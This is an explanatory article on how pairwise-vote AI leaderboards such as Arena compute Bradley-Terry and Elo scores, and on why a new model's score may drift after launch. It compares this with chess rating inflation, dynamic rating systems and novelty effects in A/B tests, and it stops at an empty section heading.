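# Novelty effects and rating drift when people rank AI models by pairwise votes

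## How votes become ratings, and why a rating can move

An arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the answer they like better. From many votes, the site computes a score for each model and sorts the models into a leaderboard. The best-known arena opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of LMSYS, a research group centred on UC Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, and is now called Arena. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes.

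AI companies cite these scores widely, and a new model's first score appears when interest in the model is high. That score may be higher than the model's score months later against the same opponents. This difference is a launch advantage, whatever its cause. One possible cause is a novelty effect, in which people respond to something because it is new and the response fades as they get used to it. Other causes would affect the leaderboard in much the same way, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how votes become scores.

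### From a prompt to a vote

Arena calls one comparison a battle. The user types whatever they like. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site offers no ready-made prompts because they wanted the variety of real use. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. A user who can't decide yet can keep chatting with both. The user can vote for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". A vote for either answer is a decisive vote.

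The models' names appear only after the user votes. Votes that users cast after seeing the names do not count towards the ranking. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, applied this rule in the first week, and it is still in Arena's *FAQ*. After each vote, the site draws a new pair of models for the next answer, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

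Some users try to get round the anonymity by asking the models who they are. At first the platform dropped conversations that contained names such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". In July 2025 it added a language model that looks for prompts meant to expose a model's identity. Votes on such prompts make up less than 4% of the total, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The same update capped the number of votes from any one very common prompt, which removed about 10% of all votes.

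Hiding the models' names prevents people from voting for a model because they have heard that it is new. A novelty effect is still possible, because a new model may write in an unfamiliar style, and voters can like that style without knowing which model wrote the answer.

### From votes to scores

Arena's scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number. If A has the number a and B has the number b, then

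P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Put differently, the logarithm of A's odds of winning equals a − b. Suppose A wins 640 of 1,000 battles against B. Its odds are 640 to 360, or about 1.78 to one. The natural logarithm of 1.78 is about 0.575, so a should exceed b by that amount. Arena converts these numbers to the more familiar Elo scale from chess, where a gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds. One unit of log-odds is then about 174 points, so A's rating is about 100 points above B's. This rescaling is "purely cosmetic", as Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil write in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

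Suppose B wins 640 of 1,000 battles against a third model, C, which puts B 100 points above C. A is then 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A will win 76% of their battles, even if the two have never met. If they do meet and A wins only 70%, no three scores can reproduce all three results exactly. The fitting procedure, maximum likelihood, picks the scores that make the whole record of votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

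The Elo system uses the same curve but gets to the scores by another road. Instead of fitting all results together, it adjusts two ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie), E is the result predicted from the two ratings, and K scales the change in rating. In its first months, Arena used a K of 4 and started every model at 1000, according to the tutorial *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024). If a newcomer rated 1000 beats a model rated 1100, its predicted result was 0.36, so it gains 4 × 0.64, or 2.56 points, and its opponent loses 2.56. If the newcomer had lost, it would have dropped only 1.44 points, because a loss was the more likely result.

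### Why Arena changed its method in December 2023

Running Elo, which updates ratings after each vote, suited a young platform. Zheng and colleagues wanted a method that could place a new model after relatively few trials, and their first leaderboard ranked nine models on 4,700 votes. But the ratings were unstable. A larger K, the factor that sets how far each vote can move a rating, lets a strong new model climb faster but also lets the last few dozen votes shift every rating.

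If a model's strength and its opponents' ratings stay constant, the variance of its running Elo rating settles at roughly K × 200 / ln 10. Even with K at 4, the standard deviation is about 19 points. The rating would keep fluctuating by about that much however many votes came in.

As a first fix, LMSYS shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders, ran Elo on each and averaged the results. This made the scores stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide. Randomizing the order also defeated the purpose of using Elo, which is to give recent games more weight.

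In December 2023, with 130,000 votes collected, LMSYS announced that *Chatbot Arena* would rate models with a single Bradley-Terry fit over all votes. It gave two reasons. Arena holds the full history of battles in one place, so it does not need the local, game-by-game updates used in chess. Most language models are also static, with fixed weights, while chess players improve and decline. The new scores were very close to the shuffled Elo averages, and the ranking was almost the same. The change mainly improved the intervals, which now properly showed the greater uncertainty about models with few votes.

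The change requires assuming stationarity, which means that the chance that one model beats another stays the same over time. LMSYS defended this assumption for the models, though it cautioned that companies can alter a hosted model without notice. It therefore pinned dated versions where it could and stopped pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4. But the outcome of a battle also depends on who votes and what they ask. If those change, stationarity can fail even when every model is frozen, meaning its weights or dated version stay fixed.

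Suppose a new model wins 55% of its first 2,000 battles against an equally good rival because voters enjoy its manner, then 50% of the next 8,000 once they no longer do. After 2,000 votes, the leaderboard shows it 35 points ahead of the rival. After 10,000, it has won 51% overall and the leaderboard shows it 7 points ahead, although the last 8,000 votes alone would show no lead. The published score falls late and by too little because the fit still includes the early votes. Running Elo would have reached the new level within several hundred battles and then fluctuated around it.

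Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an online score, which adapts when conditions change but never converges, and a batch score, which converges if there is a fixed truth to converge on but does not adapt. Chiang and colleagues compute their confidence intervals using standard errors that hold up even if real win rates don't follow the Bradley-Terry curve. Those intervals don't account for drift, meaning a change over time in ratings or verdicts although the rated model has not changed. In the example above, a valid interval would surround the average over the whole period rather than the model's current performance.

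### Differences, anchors and newcomers

Adding 500 to every score on the leaderboard would leave every predicted win rate the same, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A score of 1500 means nothing on its own. The leaderboard's operators have to set the zero point by convention, usually by choosing one model as an anchor and holding its score constant. For instance, Arena's early ranking code could fix the open model LLaMA-13B at 800 points and shift all other scores to match.

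Scores from two fits with different zero points can't be compared. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking package, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1124. The leader of the November 2026 text leaderboard had 1527. The 403-point difference can't be used to predict how often the newer model would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the two zero points are unrelated. On a single scale, a gap that size would mean that the higher-rated model wins about ten battles in eleven.

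If voters gradually come to like the anchor model's answers less while their other opinions stay the same, every other model's rating rises because the anchor's is fixed. Anyone tracking one model's raw rating over time will mistake this for improvement. A launch advantage therefore has to be measured relative to the same opponents.

The two methods also differ in how a strong newcomer affects the other models' ratings. Under running Elo, whatever one model gains the other loses, so the total number of points changes only when a model enters with its starting 1000. If a strong newcomer joins a pool of 40 models that average 1000 and climbs to 1200, the other 40 lose those 200 points, five each on average, even though none of them has got worse. Refitted, anchored Bradley-Terry ratings have no fixed total. The newcomer's rating is one more unknown in the calculation, and the fit can set it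 as high as the votes require without changing the others.

A new model can still change the other models' ratings in another way. Suppose A is rated 100 points above B, and the new model belongs 100 points above A. It should then win 64% of its battles against A and 76% against B, and if it does, A and B keep their ratings. If it wins 70% against both, its votes are evidence that A and B are equally strong, and the fit moves their ratings closer together. This happens because one rating per model can't match both those results and the 100-point gap between A and B, not because the new model is strong.

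LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which adds terms to the same regression for differences in answer length and in formatting such as headers, bold type and lists. These terms remove the effect of length and formatting from a model's score. In the first results, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

### How little separates the leaders

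At the top of the leaderboard the gaps are small enough that a modest launch advantage could decide the order. The Chinese technology site IT之家 publishes a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, and IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives these first five places for text in the week to 6 September:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6, high effort (Anthropic) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 |
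| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (Anthropic) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7, high effort (Anthropic) | 1502 ± 4 | 60,103 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2, extra-high effort (Meta) | 1499 ± 10 | 3,240 |

The first-place model led the second by two points, a predicted win rate of 50.3%. The third-place model had joined the list that week, and its rating interval ran from 1493 to 1515. Arena now shows a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst places that the overlapping intervals allow. By that measure, the third-place model could have ranked anywhere from first to tenth or lower.

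By late November Google's models held the top three places, and the gaps had widened slightly. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. First and fifteenth place were 34 points apart, which makes the leader a 55-to-45 favourite against the fifteenth-placed model. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party copy of Arena's default, style-controlled ranking, lists an interval of 1518 to 1537 for Gemini 4 Carbon in its first days, based on 4,403 votes. A week earlier Argon's interval had been 1511 to 1524.

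When a model wins about half its battles, one more percentage point of win rate adds about 7 points to its score. If one battle in a hundred flips from a loss to a win because the model feels new to voters, or because launch-week prompts happen to suit it, the model gains as much as the gap between first and second place in November. Detecting that shift would take thousands of votes.

### Where a launch advantage could come from

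Suppose a frozen model loses 15 rating points against the same opponents in the months after its release. Each explanation for the drop makes different predictions about what else we would see.

Voters may have liked a model's unfamiliar manner at first and then grown tired of it, which is the novelty effect proper. In that case the model's win rate should fall gradually on the same kinds of prompts and against the same rivals. It should also fall further among regular visitors than among first-time voters, who have had less chance to get bored. If voters' tastes change more generally, so that they become less tolerant of flattery, for example, then all flattering models lose ground from the same date, whether they are one month old or twelve. Comparing models with different release dates can therefore help distinguish a novelty effect from a general change of taste.

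A rating may also move because the prompts have changed. Chiang and colleagues saw the number of votes spike whenever they introduced new models, and people who come to try a new release may ask for different things than the usual voters do. If they send more programming tasks and the new model programs well, its rating starts high and falls as the prompt mix (the shares of languages, topics and difficulty levels) returns to normal. Its win rate within each category, including programming, stays flat. Older models that are good at programming should rise and fall along with it. A model that is weak on launch-week prompts will instead gain later. Arena allows for this kind of movement when it labels a rating "preliminary" because it rests partly on votes from before the public release.

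Selection can inflate a model's score before its release. Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows companies to test several unreleased variants of a model on real users. If a company tests ten variants and publishes the one with the highest score, that score tends to be too high because the variant was chosen partly for its luck, a distortion statisticians call the winner's curse. New votes should then imply a lower score from the first day after release and stay at that level rather than declining gradually. The published score should drift down towards that level as the new votes dilute the lucky earlier ones. If voters really do prefer the chosen variant to the others, that part of its lead should last.

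Sampling determines which opponents a model faces and how often. Arena's policy allows it to show new and leading models more frequently, and it reweights the votes so that this should not bias the scores. The choice of opponents can still affect a model's average score because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe voters exactly, as the case of A, B and the newcomer showed. A model compared mostly with the leaders in its first weeks can therefore get a somewhat different score from the one it would get against the whole field. As its opponents become more varied, its score shifts up or down, while its win rate against each rival stays the same. Anyone who has the votes for each pair can therefore check for this effect fairly easily.

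A rating can move by chance alone. Arena lists a model once its rating has settled, after at least 1,000 votes, and at that minimum the interval is about ±20 points. Across all releases, early errors of that size should cancel out, with about as many scores rising afterwards as falling. But people remember the models that entered at number one, and those are more likely to have had lucky early votes. Their ratings will fall on average even if the voters, prompts and sampling never change and nobody has selected anything in private. A list of famous launches followed by disappointing scores is therefore weak evidence of a novelty effect, and a fair test has to include models that entered at lower ranks, such as fortieth.

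## Chess: inflation and deflation in a rating pool

Chess federations have used Elo ratings since 1960 and have found that ratings can drift for years even when players' strength stays the same. Inflation means that a given rating, such as 1800, comes to represent weaker play than it once did, and deflation means that it comes to represent stronger play. Nobody votes on chess games, so taste plays no part in this drift, and much of it comes from how the ratings are calculated.

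### How improving players drain the pool

As long as both players have the same K, a game only moves points from one to the other, so the pool's total changes only when somebody joins or leaves. Suppose a junior joins at 1400, improves, and retires years later at 2000. The other players then have 600 fewer points between them, or 0.6 each in a pool of 1,000. After 100 such careers, their average rating has dropped by 60 points, even if they all play as well as before.

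Arpad Elo, the physicist who designed the system, explained in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978) why a rating pool deflates without correction. A player who enters at a rating Ri and quits at Rq removes Rq − Ri points from the pool. This difference is usually positive because players seldom decline in old age to the level at which they started. Elo compared the deflation to falling prices under the gold standard, when the money supply could not keep up with the economy.

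The loss falls first on those who play an improving player before that player's rating catches up. By Elo's calculation, a player who is 50 points stronger than their rating shifts the expected score by up to 7 percentage points, so their opponent undeservedly loses up to 0.07 × K points, whatever the result. Elo found the pattern in data on 1,172 players from large US Open tournaments. Juniors rated under 1700 gained 30.8 points on average, while adults rated over 1700 lost 10.7.

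### Putting points back

Elo's remedies included a large K for newcomers. For example, a junior rated 1400 who already plays at 1600 strength might score five out of ten against an adult rated 1600. The expected score from their ratings is 2.4. With K at 20 for both, 52 points pass from the adult to the junior. With K at 40 for the junior, the junior gains 104 and the adult still loses 52, so the pool gains 52 points. The junior also reaches the right rating sooner, so later opponents lose fewer points.

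US Chess, the American federation, now uses a sliding scale. For players with eight or fewer games, the rules that Glickman and Doan (2025) set out in *The US Chess Rating system* use a separate formula. It looks for the rating at which a newcomer's expected score matches the actual one. After that,

K = 800 / (N′ + m)

where m is the number of games in the event and N′ measures how much the player's earlier games reveal about their strength, up to a maximum of 50. In a four-round event, K is 80 for a player with an N′ of 6 and about 15 for one with an N′ of 50. US Chess also runs the calculation twice, using the opponents' updated ratings the second time. An adult who loses to an underrated child therefore loses fewer points, because the second run rates the child higher.

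Bonus points add to the pool more directly, because no opponent loses points to offset them. If a player's ordinary gain, K(S − E), exceeds a threshold of B√m, the player receives the excess again as a bonus. Suppose a player with a K of 33.3 scores one point more than expected over four rounds (m = 4), for an ordinary gain of 33.3 points. With B at 14, the threshold is 28 points and the bonus is 5.3; with B at 10, the threshold is 20 and the bonus is 13.3.

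Rating floors also create points. An established US player's rating cannot fall below a floor roughly 200 points under its peak, so a player who once reached 1941 can't drop below 1700. If that player declines to 1500 strength and their rating reaches the floor, opponents still gain points by beating them, but the player loses none. In the 1990s US Chess lowered its floors by 100 points without adding points elsewhere, and ratings deflated until 2000, according to Glickman's *Ratings Committee Report* (2024).

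To tell whether points are missing, the committee tracks active players aged 35 to 45, whose strength it assumes is fairly stable, and tries to keep their ratings near the level of late 1997. It cut B from 14 to 12 in 2023, but Glickman's *Ratings Committee Report* for 2025 found ratings still falling and well below the target. The committee then cut B to 10. At one team event with about 1,500 players, this raised the number who earned a bonus from about 220 to 280, according to a US Chess forum thread, *2025 Rerate with Lowered Bonus Threshold*. Glickman's *Ratings Committee Report* for 2026 noted a modest rebound, but ratings were still below the 1997 level and many players were at their rating floors.

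### FIDE's reform of 2024

The International Chess Federation, FIDE, let the problem grow for longer and then corrected it in one step. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, its consultant, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2024), compared five years of results with the Elo table. The table predicts that a player rated 200 points above the opponent will score 76%, but such favourites scored 68%. Against 1400-rated opponents, players rated 1000 did much better than predicted and players rated 2000 did much worse. Between 1000 and 2000, real differences in strength were about 60% as large as the ratings implied.

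Sonas traced this mainly to players' first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of new players started between 1600 and 1899. Some started too low and took points from the pool, others started too high and gave points back, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Later, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199. Players who started there were already underrated before they improved, and they took points from established opponents, who became underrated in turn. The underrating spread upwards and reached the best players last, because they mostly play each other.

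On 1 March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by this formula:

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 − old rating)

A player rated 1000 moved to 1400, one rated 1500 moved to 1700, and one rated 1990 gained four points. This shrank the gap between any two players rated below 2000 to 60% of its former size, which matches Sonas's estimate. FIDE also raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400. It began calculating first ratings as if each new player had also drawn two games against 1800-rated opponents, which pulls extreme first ratings towards the middle.

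Sonas simulated the reform as if FIDE had introduced it in January 2022. In the simulation, the reform removed about two-thirds of the gap between favourites' expected and actual scores. The rest remained mainly because the reform did not directly change ratings above 2000. Sonas also warned that deflation could return through games between improving juniors. Both players have a K of 40, so these games add no points to the pool.

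Early evaluations suggest that the reform corrected the accumulated error better than it stopped the cause. In *FIDE rating changes*, the chess blogger vladchess found that the 28,529 players who joined the list between March and October 2024 had an average rating of 1571. Newcomers in a comparable period of 2023 had averaged 1331, which the formula converts to 1599. New players were therefore entering slightly closer to the bottom than before, despite the imaginary draws, though the 2024 newcomers may have been weaker players. With data up to June 2025, vladchess still found deflation worldwide in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*. According to a later post on Lichess, a chess website, the compression reduced the loss from a single game against an underrated junior but left the mechanism in place.

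### Judging the moves instead of the results

Game results alone can't show whether ratings have inflated, because they only compare players with each other. Even a simple count of players can be interpreted in conflicting ways. The number of players rated 2200 or higher stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010, while the number of weaker players grew fast. Sonas took this as a sign that deflation had reached the masters. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth had earlier fitted the growth of nearly the same group to a curve used in biology for animal populations with limited resources. They expected the number to level off near 22,250 without any drift in the ratings.

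In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth rated players by the quality of their moves, as judged by a chess engine, instead of by game results. They collected games from 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09 in which both players' ratings were within about 10 points of a round number such as 2400 or 2500. The engine, Rybka 3, evaluated up to 50 possible moves in each position. They left out the first eight turns of each game and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. The analysis covered over 6,000 games and took six to eight hours per game on one processor core.

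A simple count of mistakes would be unfair, because some positions offer one obvious move and others offer five that are almost equally good. Regan and Haworth therefore modelled the probability of every available move. If move i is worse than the best move by δᵢ, after a correction for how far ahead either side already is, then

yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c) and pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ)

where p₀ is the probability of the best move and all the probabilities add up to 1. If the best move has a probability of 50% and another move has a y of 0.5, that move has a probability of 25%. The number s measures how well a player tells slightly worse moves from the best one, and a smaller s means finer judgement. The number c measures how reliably the player avoids bad moves.

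Regan and Haworth fitted these numbers to each group of players. For players rated 2500, s was 0.091 in the 1970s, 0.092 in the 1990s and 0.093 in the 2000s. They concluded that there had been "little or no" inflation. In their later paper with Bartlomiej Macieja, a Polish grandmaster, they translated s and c into Elo points. They calculated the average error that a player with those values would make on a common set of positions, and converted it with a straight-line formula, 3571 − 15,413 × error. This gave the following move-quality ratings:

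| Official rating | 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

Inflation would make the numbers fall from left to right. They fall in the top two rows, by about 20 points over thirty years, but rise by 29 and 47 points in the bottom two. Regan and colleagues consider only the first three digits meaningful, so the table gives little support for a general trend in either direction.

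Regan and Haworth estimated that the engine, at the depth used, played at about 2650 to 2700, no better than the best players in the sample, so some of the "errors" it found in their games may have been good moves. The conversion to Elo points also relies on the official ratings of 2006–09, so it can't show whether those ratings were right. It is still enough to test for inflation, which only requires knowing whether the relation between rating and move quality had changed.

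A harder objection is that players in 2009 could memorise engine-checked openings, often well past the eighth move. Those moves would look better than the players' own judgement, which could hide some inflation. Regan and colleagues answer that they care only about the quality of the moves on the board, wherever they came from. The strength of that answer depends on whether a rating should measure the moves or the talent behind them. The researchers also concede that the model may favour positional players over tactical ones, because it doesn't measure how hard a player makes the game for the opponent.

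None of this contradicts Sonas, because the comparison across periods covers only players rated 2200 and above and ends in 2009. The deflation Sonas describes starts among much weaker players and became far worse after 2009. In *Pandemic Lag* (2021), Regan still described FIDE's ratings as stable by the move-quality measure. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023), Regan responded to Sonas's proposal by advocating even more radical measures.

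### What carries over to a refitted leaderboard

Arena's Bradley-Terry fit has no pool of points to drain. Elo used a similar fit to rate nine masters of the mid-nineteenth century, including Paul Morphy. He took 342 games, gave every player the same starting rating and recalculated all the ratings together until they stopped changing. The gaps between ratings also can't stretch in such a fit as FIDE's did. If favourites score 68%, the fit puts them about 131 points ahead instead of 200.

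The fit also corrects errors in newcomers' ratings. In chess, an adult who lost points to an underrated child doesn't get them back when the child's strength becomes known. A refit revises the ratings of the newcomer and all its past opponents at once.

But a newcomer's own first rating remains uncertain. From 2010 to 2013, chess players whose first rating was above 2000 lost points on average over their next 15 games. Sonas found this striking because many of them were probably young and still improving. Their first ratings had been too high, as one would expect if good luck had contributed to them. AI models that enter a leaderboard near the top run the same risk. Their risk is probably smaller, because a first chess rating rests on only a handful of games.

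AI model ratings, like chess ratings, also depend on a reference. US Chess gives players who arrive with a FIDE rating a converted US rating, so it had to change its conversion formula when FIDE raised its ratings. The new formula converted a FIDE rating of 1800 to a US rating of 1947 instead of the correct 1747. US Chess had to recalculate a year of ratings because of this error, which was unrelated to the players' results. The coefficients suggest that the committee had applied FIDE's compression a second time instead of undoing it.

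The committee's monitoring group has a similar weakness. If 40-year-olds play better chess today than 40-year-olds did in 1997, holding their ratings at the 1997 level causes deflation, because each rating now represents stronger play. Frozen models don't have this particular problem, because their answers don't improve with age or study.

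## Tennis, Go and online games: ratings that let strength change

Chess, Go and tennis players get better and worse over the years, and since the 1990s statisticians have built rating systems that allow for this. Most keep the Bradley-Terry curve, or one very like it, and drop the assumption of stationarity. They assume instead that each player's strength follows a random walk, changing between games by small random steps that are as likely to go up as down:

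strength now = strength before + a random step with variance τ² × (time elapsed)

*A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) uses this framework to compare the main systems. In it, τ sets how fast strength can change. If τ is zero, strength never changes, so the model is a static Bradley-Terry model like Arena's. Uncertainty about a competitor then shrinks towards zero as results accumulate. If τ is above zero, uncertainty grows again between games.

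### One update, with and without change

Suppose a competitor has a rating of 1500 with a standard deviation of 10, and new results, taken alone, point to 1530 with a standard deviation of 11. The updated rating is an average of the two numbers, with more weight on the more certain one:

new rating = 1500 + g × 30, where g = P / (P + 11²)

P is the variance of the old rating. In a static model P is 10², or 100, so g is 0.45 and the rating rises to about 1514. Suppose the competitor's strength may have changed since the last results, by a random step with a standard deviation of 20. This adds 20², or 400, to P. With P at 500, g is 0.81 and the rating rises to about 1524.

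If the competitor's strength has risen to 1530, the second rating is 6 points too low and the static rating is 16 too low. But if the competitor was lucky and still plays at 1500, the second rating is 24 points too high and the static rating only 14.

If equally informative results arrive every month, the static rating's standard deviation falls to about 3 after ten more months. If the competitor then improves by 30 points, the static rating rises by only about 2 in the following month, while the rating that lets strength change rises by about 24. However, the second rating's standard deviation never falls much below 10, and the rating keeps fluctuating by about 9 points even if the competitor's strength stays the same. τ therefore has to be large enough for the rating to follow real changes but small enough that noise doesn't look like change.

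Glicko, which Mark Glickman published in 1999, applied this reasoning to chess. Elo stores one number per player, while Glicko also stores the rating's standard deviation. A player who returns after a long break has an uncertain rating, so the first few results move it much more than they would move the rating of someone who plays every week. US Chess gets a similar effect by giving newcomers a larger K. Glickman's later version, Glicko-2, also estimates how erratic each player's strength is.

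### How much better the predictions get

The best value of τ is the one that would have predicted past results most accurately. In *Whole-History Rating*, Coulom compared six rating systems the same way, using games from KGS, an online Go server. Coulom tuned each system on 726,648 games played between 2000 and 2005, then counted how often it correctly predicted the winner in 2.3 million later games.

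| System | How it uses past games | Winners predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Updates one number per player | 55.12% |
| Glicko | Updates a rating and its uncertainty | 55.52% |
| TrueSkill | Updates a rating and its uncertainty | 55.54% |
| Static Bradley-Terry | Refits all games with equal weight | 55.67% |
| Decayed history | Refits all games, with less weight on old ones | 55.70% |
| Whole-History Rating | Refits all games, with strength following a random walk | 55.79% |

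The rates are low partly because the server pairs players of similar strength. Differences of more than about 0.09 percentage points are statistically significant.

Whole-History Rating estimates a player's strength on each day they played. It fits these estimates to all the results while avoiding large jumps from day to day. This took 252 seconds on the first set of games, compared with 0.4 seconds for Elo.

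It beat Elo by 0.67 percentage points, but the static fit beat Elo by 0.55, so most of the improvement came from keeping every game and only a little from allowing strength to change. As in chess, the incremental systems (Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill) don't correct the ratings of a newcomer's past opponents when the newcomer's own rating changes.

Coulom was surprised that the static fit did so well, because many KGS players were beginners who improved a lot during the test period. It probably did well because experienced players, whose strength was steadier, outnumbered the beginners. The best-performing τ was also small, allowing a player's strength to change by about 4 points in a day, or 20 in four weeks.

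Decayed history, which gives older games less weight, is the simplest way to let ratings change. In Coulom's test, the best setting gave a year-old game about 40% of the weight of a new one. But a player's rating becomes uncertain very quickly during a break and can jump when the player returns. Some researchers similarly discount old data when training AI models on human preferences.

In tennis, including more details about each match improved predictions more than tracking uncertainty in the ratings did. Ingram extended Elo to include margins of victory, tournament level, and separate but related skills on different court surfaces. The best version correctly predicted 65.8% of men's professional matches in 2018 and 2019, compared with 63.7% for Elo and 63.5% for Glicko, which tracks uncertainty. Under plain Elo, a clay specialist's rating tends to rise during the clay season and fall on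 grass, even if the player's skill on each surface stays the same. Similarly, a change in the mix of prompts can shift an AI model's score even if the model stays the same.

Researchers have also applied dynamic Bradley-Terry models, in which the scores vary over time, to team sports. According to *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023), Fahrmeir and Tutz were the first to do so, in 1994. In *Dynamic Bradley-Terry modelling of sports tournaments* (2013), Cattelan, Varin and Firth modelled national competitions that last several months, during which a team's ability is likely to change. Their method updates each team's ability by combining its previous level with the latest result.

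*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) offers an alternative to the random walk. It estimates how scores change while assuming very little about the form of the change. Its statistical guarantees hold even if real win rates don't follow the Bradley-Terry curve, which would be useful for arena votes because their win rates don't follow it exactly.

### Estimating the present and revising the past

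Filtering estimates a player's strength at a given time using only the results up to that time. Smoothing also uses later results, so it can revise old estimates. Elo is a filtering method, so a player's games in 2020 don't change their 2015 rating.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live, also began as a filter. Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2008), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, turned it into a smoother. Suppose A beats B, and B later beats a very strong player several times. A's win now looks more impressive, but the original TrueSkill could not go back and raise A's rating. The new version passes information forwards and backwards through the years until the estimates stop changing.

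Dangauthier and colleagues applied TrueSkill Through Time to 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006. Bobby Fischer hardly played between 1972 and 1992, so the uncertainty about his strength grows during those years. The uncertainty starts to shrink before 1992 because his rematch against Boris Spassky that year is also evidence of his strength in the years just before.

The model fitted the games best when it let a player's strength change by about 60 points a year, on a scale where new players' strengths have a standard deviation of 400. It fitted worse when strength stayed constant for life or when each year's strength was independent of the last. On average, the model gave each game's actual result about 8% more probability than predicting the same odds for every game did. A version that also estimated each player's ability to force a draw added about another 9%.

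Landfried and Mocskos (2025), who published a software package for TrueSkill Through Time, argue that most rating methods in the video game industry produce unreliable initial estimates and ratings that can't be compared between distant dates. Either problem would make a launch advantage hard to measure.

Suppose launch-week votes for an AI model point to 1530 with a standard deviation of 11, and votes from a later month point to 1500 with a standard deviation of 5. A leaderboard would have published 1530 in launch week. A smoothed estimate of the launch score depends on how far the model's appeal to voters could have changed in between:

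| Standard deviation of the change | Smoothed launch score | Smoothed later score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (static) | 1505 | 1505 | 0 |
| 10 | 1515 | 1503 | 12 |
| 20 | 1523 | 1501 | 22 |

The static model treats the whole difference as chance, while the others treat some or most of it as a real fall. So although the AI model's published score at launch was 1530, that score may overstate how much voters liked it that week. A static refit months later gives the AI model one score for the whole period, so it can't show whether the model had a launch advantage.

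Smoothing can't settle this from one model's votes, because two scores are too few to show how fast scores usually change. An analyst would have to estimate that rate from many models. Even then, rises and falls are equally likely in a random walk, while a launch advantage would make new models' scores fall more often than they rise. Smoothing would shrink those falls but not reverse them. A more direct test would add a term for time since release and check whether scores tend to fall with age.

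### When the competitor can't change

All these methods were designed for players whose skill changes. A frozen AI model's skill stays the same, so if its score moves by more than chance allows, the cause must be the voters, the prompts, the opponents or the way the company serves the model. For example, the company may have added new hidden instructions or started running the model more cheaply. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) treats the fixed versions on Arena as an advantage for studying human judgement, because researchers can rule out a decline in the models.

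Static ratings, which Coulom considers appropriate for computers, suit only a program that stays the same. Coulom's own Go program, Crazy Stone, had an account in the KGS data and improved greatly during 2007. Its rating needed to change because different versions played under the same name. The same is true of an AI model that a company updates without renaming it.

Time-varying scores share a limitation with ordinary ones, because battles only reveal differences between models. Dangauthier and colleagues discuss a version of this problem raised by Rod Edwards, who rated nineteenth-century chess players. If two equal players learn the same new idea at the same time and play only each other, their results don't change, so no rating system can detect the improvement. Dangauthier and colleagues suggest that improvement may still be detectable in a larger pool, where some players learn new ideas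 before others. Similarly, if voters became equally stricter about every model, win rates would stay the same and no model's relative score would fall. A novelty effect is easier to detect because it would favour new models over old ones.

Some researchers have begun to fit changing scores to arena votes, mainly to answer other questions. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, gave each model a separate score for every week to check their finding that votes between closely related models are unusually one-sided. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) applies Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online form of Bradley-Terry to arena-style votes to study ties. These systems normally move two models' ratings closer together after a tie. With online Bradley-Terry, leaving ratings unchanged after ties improved predictions by about 1% in relative terms, but skipping the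 same number of updates at random did not help. The usual update may therefore give ties too much weight as evidence that two models are equally good. When a model is tracked over time, a change in how often voters choose "tie" could move its score even if its record in decisive votes stayed the same.

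## Product experiments: measuring novelty effects in A/B tests

Website operators face the same problem as arenas whenever they change something, because users may respond differently in the first week than they will later. But they can choose who sees the change, which makes the effect of newness easier to isolate. In an A/B test, they show a new version (the treatment) to a random share of users and the old version (the control) to the rest. Each user stays in the same group throughout. Holidays and news events affect both groups, so a difference between the groups, called the treatment effect, comes from the change or from chance.

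*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. Companies care more about the effect after six months or a year, so they have to predict it from early results.

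### Novelty and primacy effects

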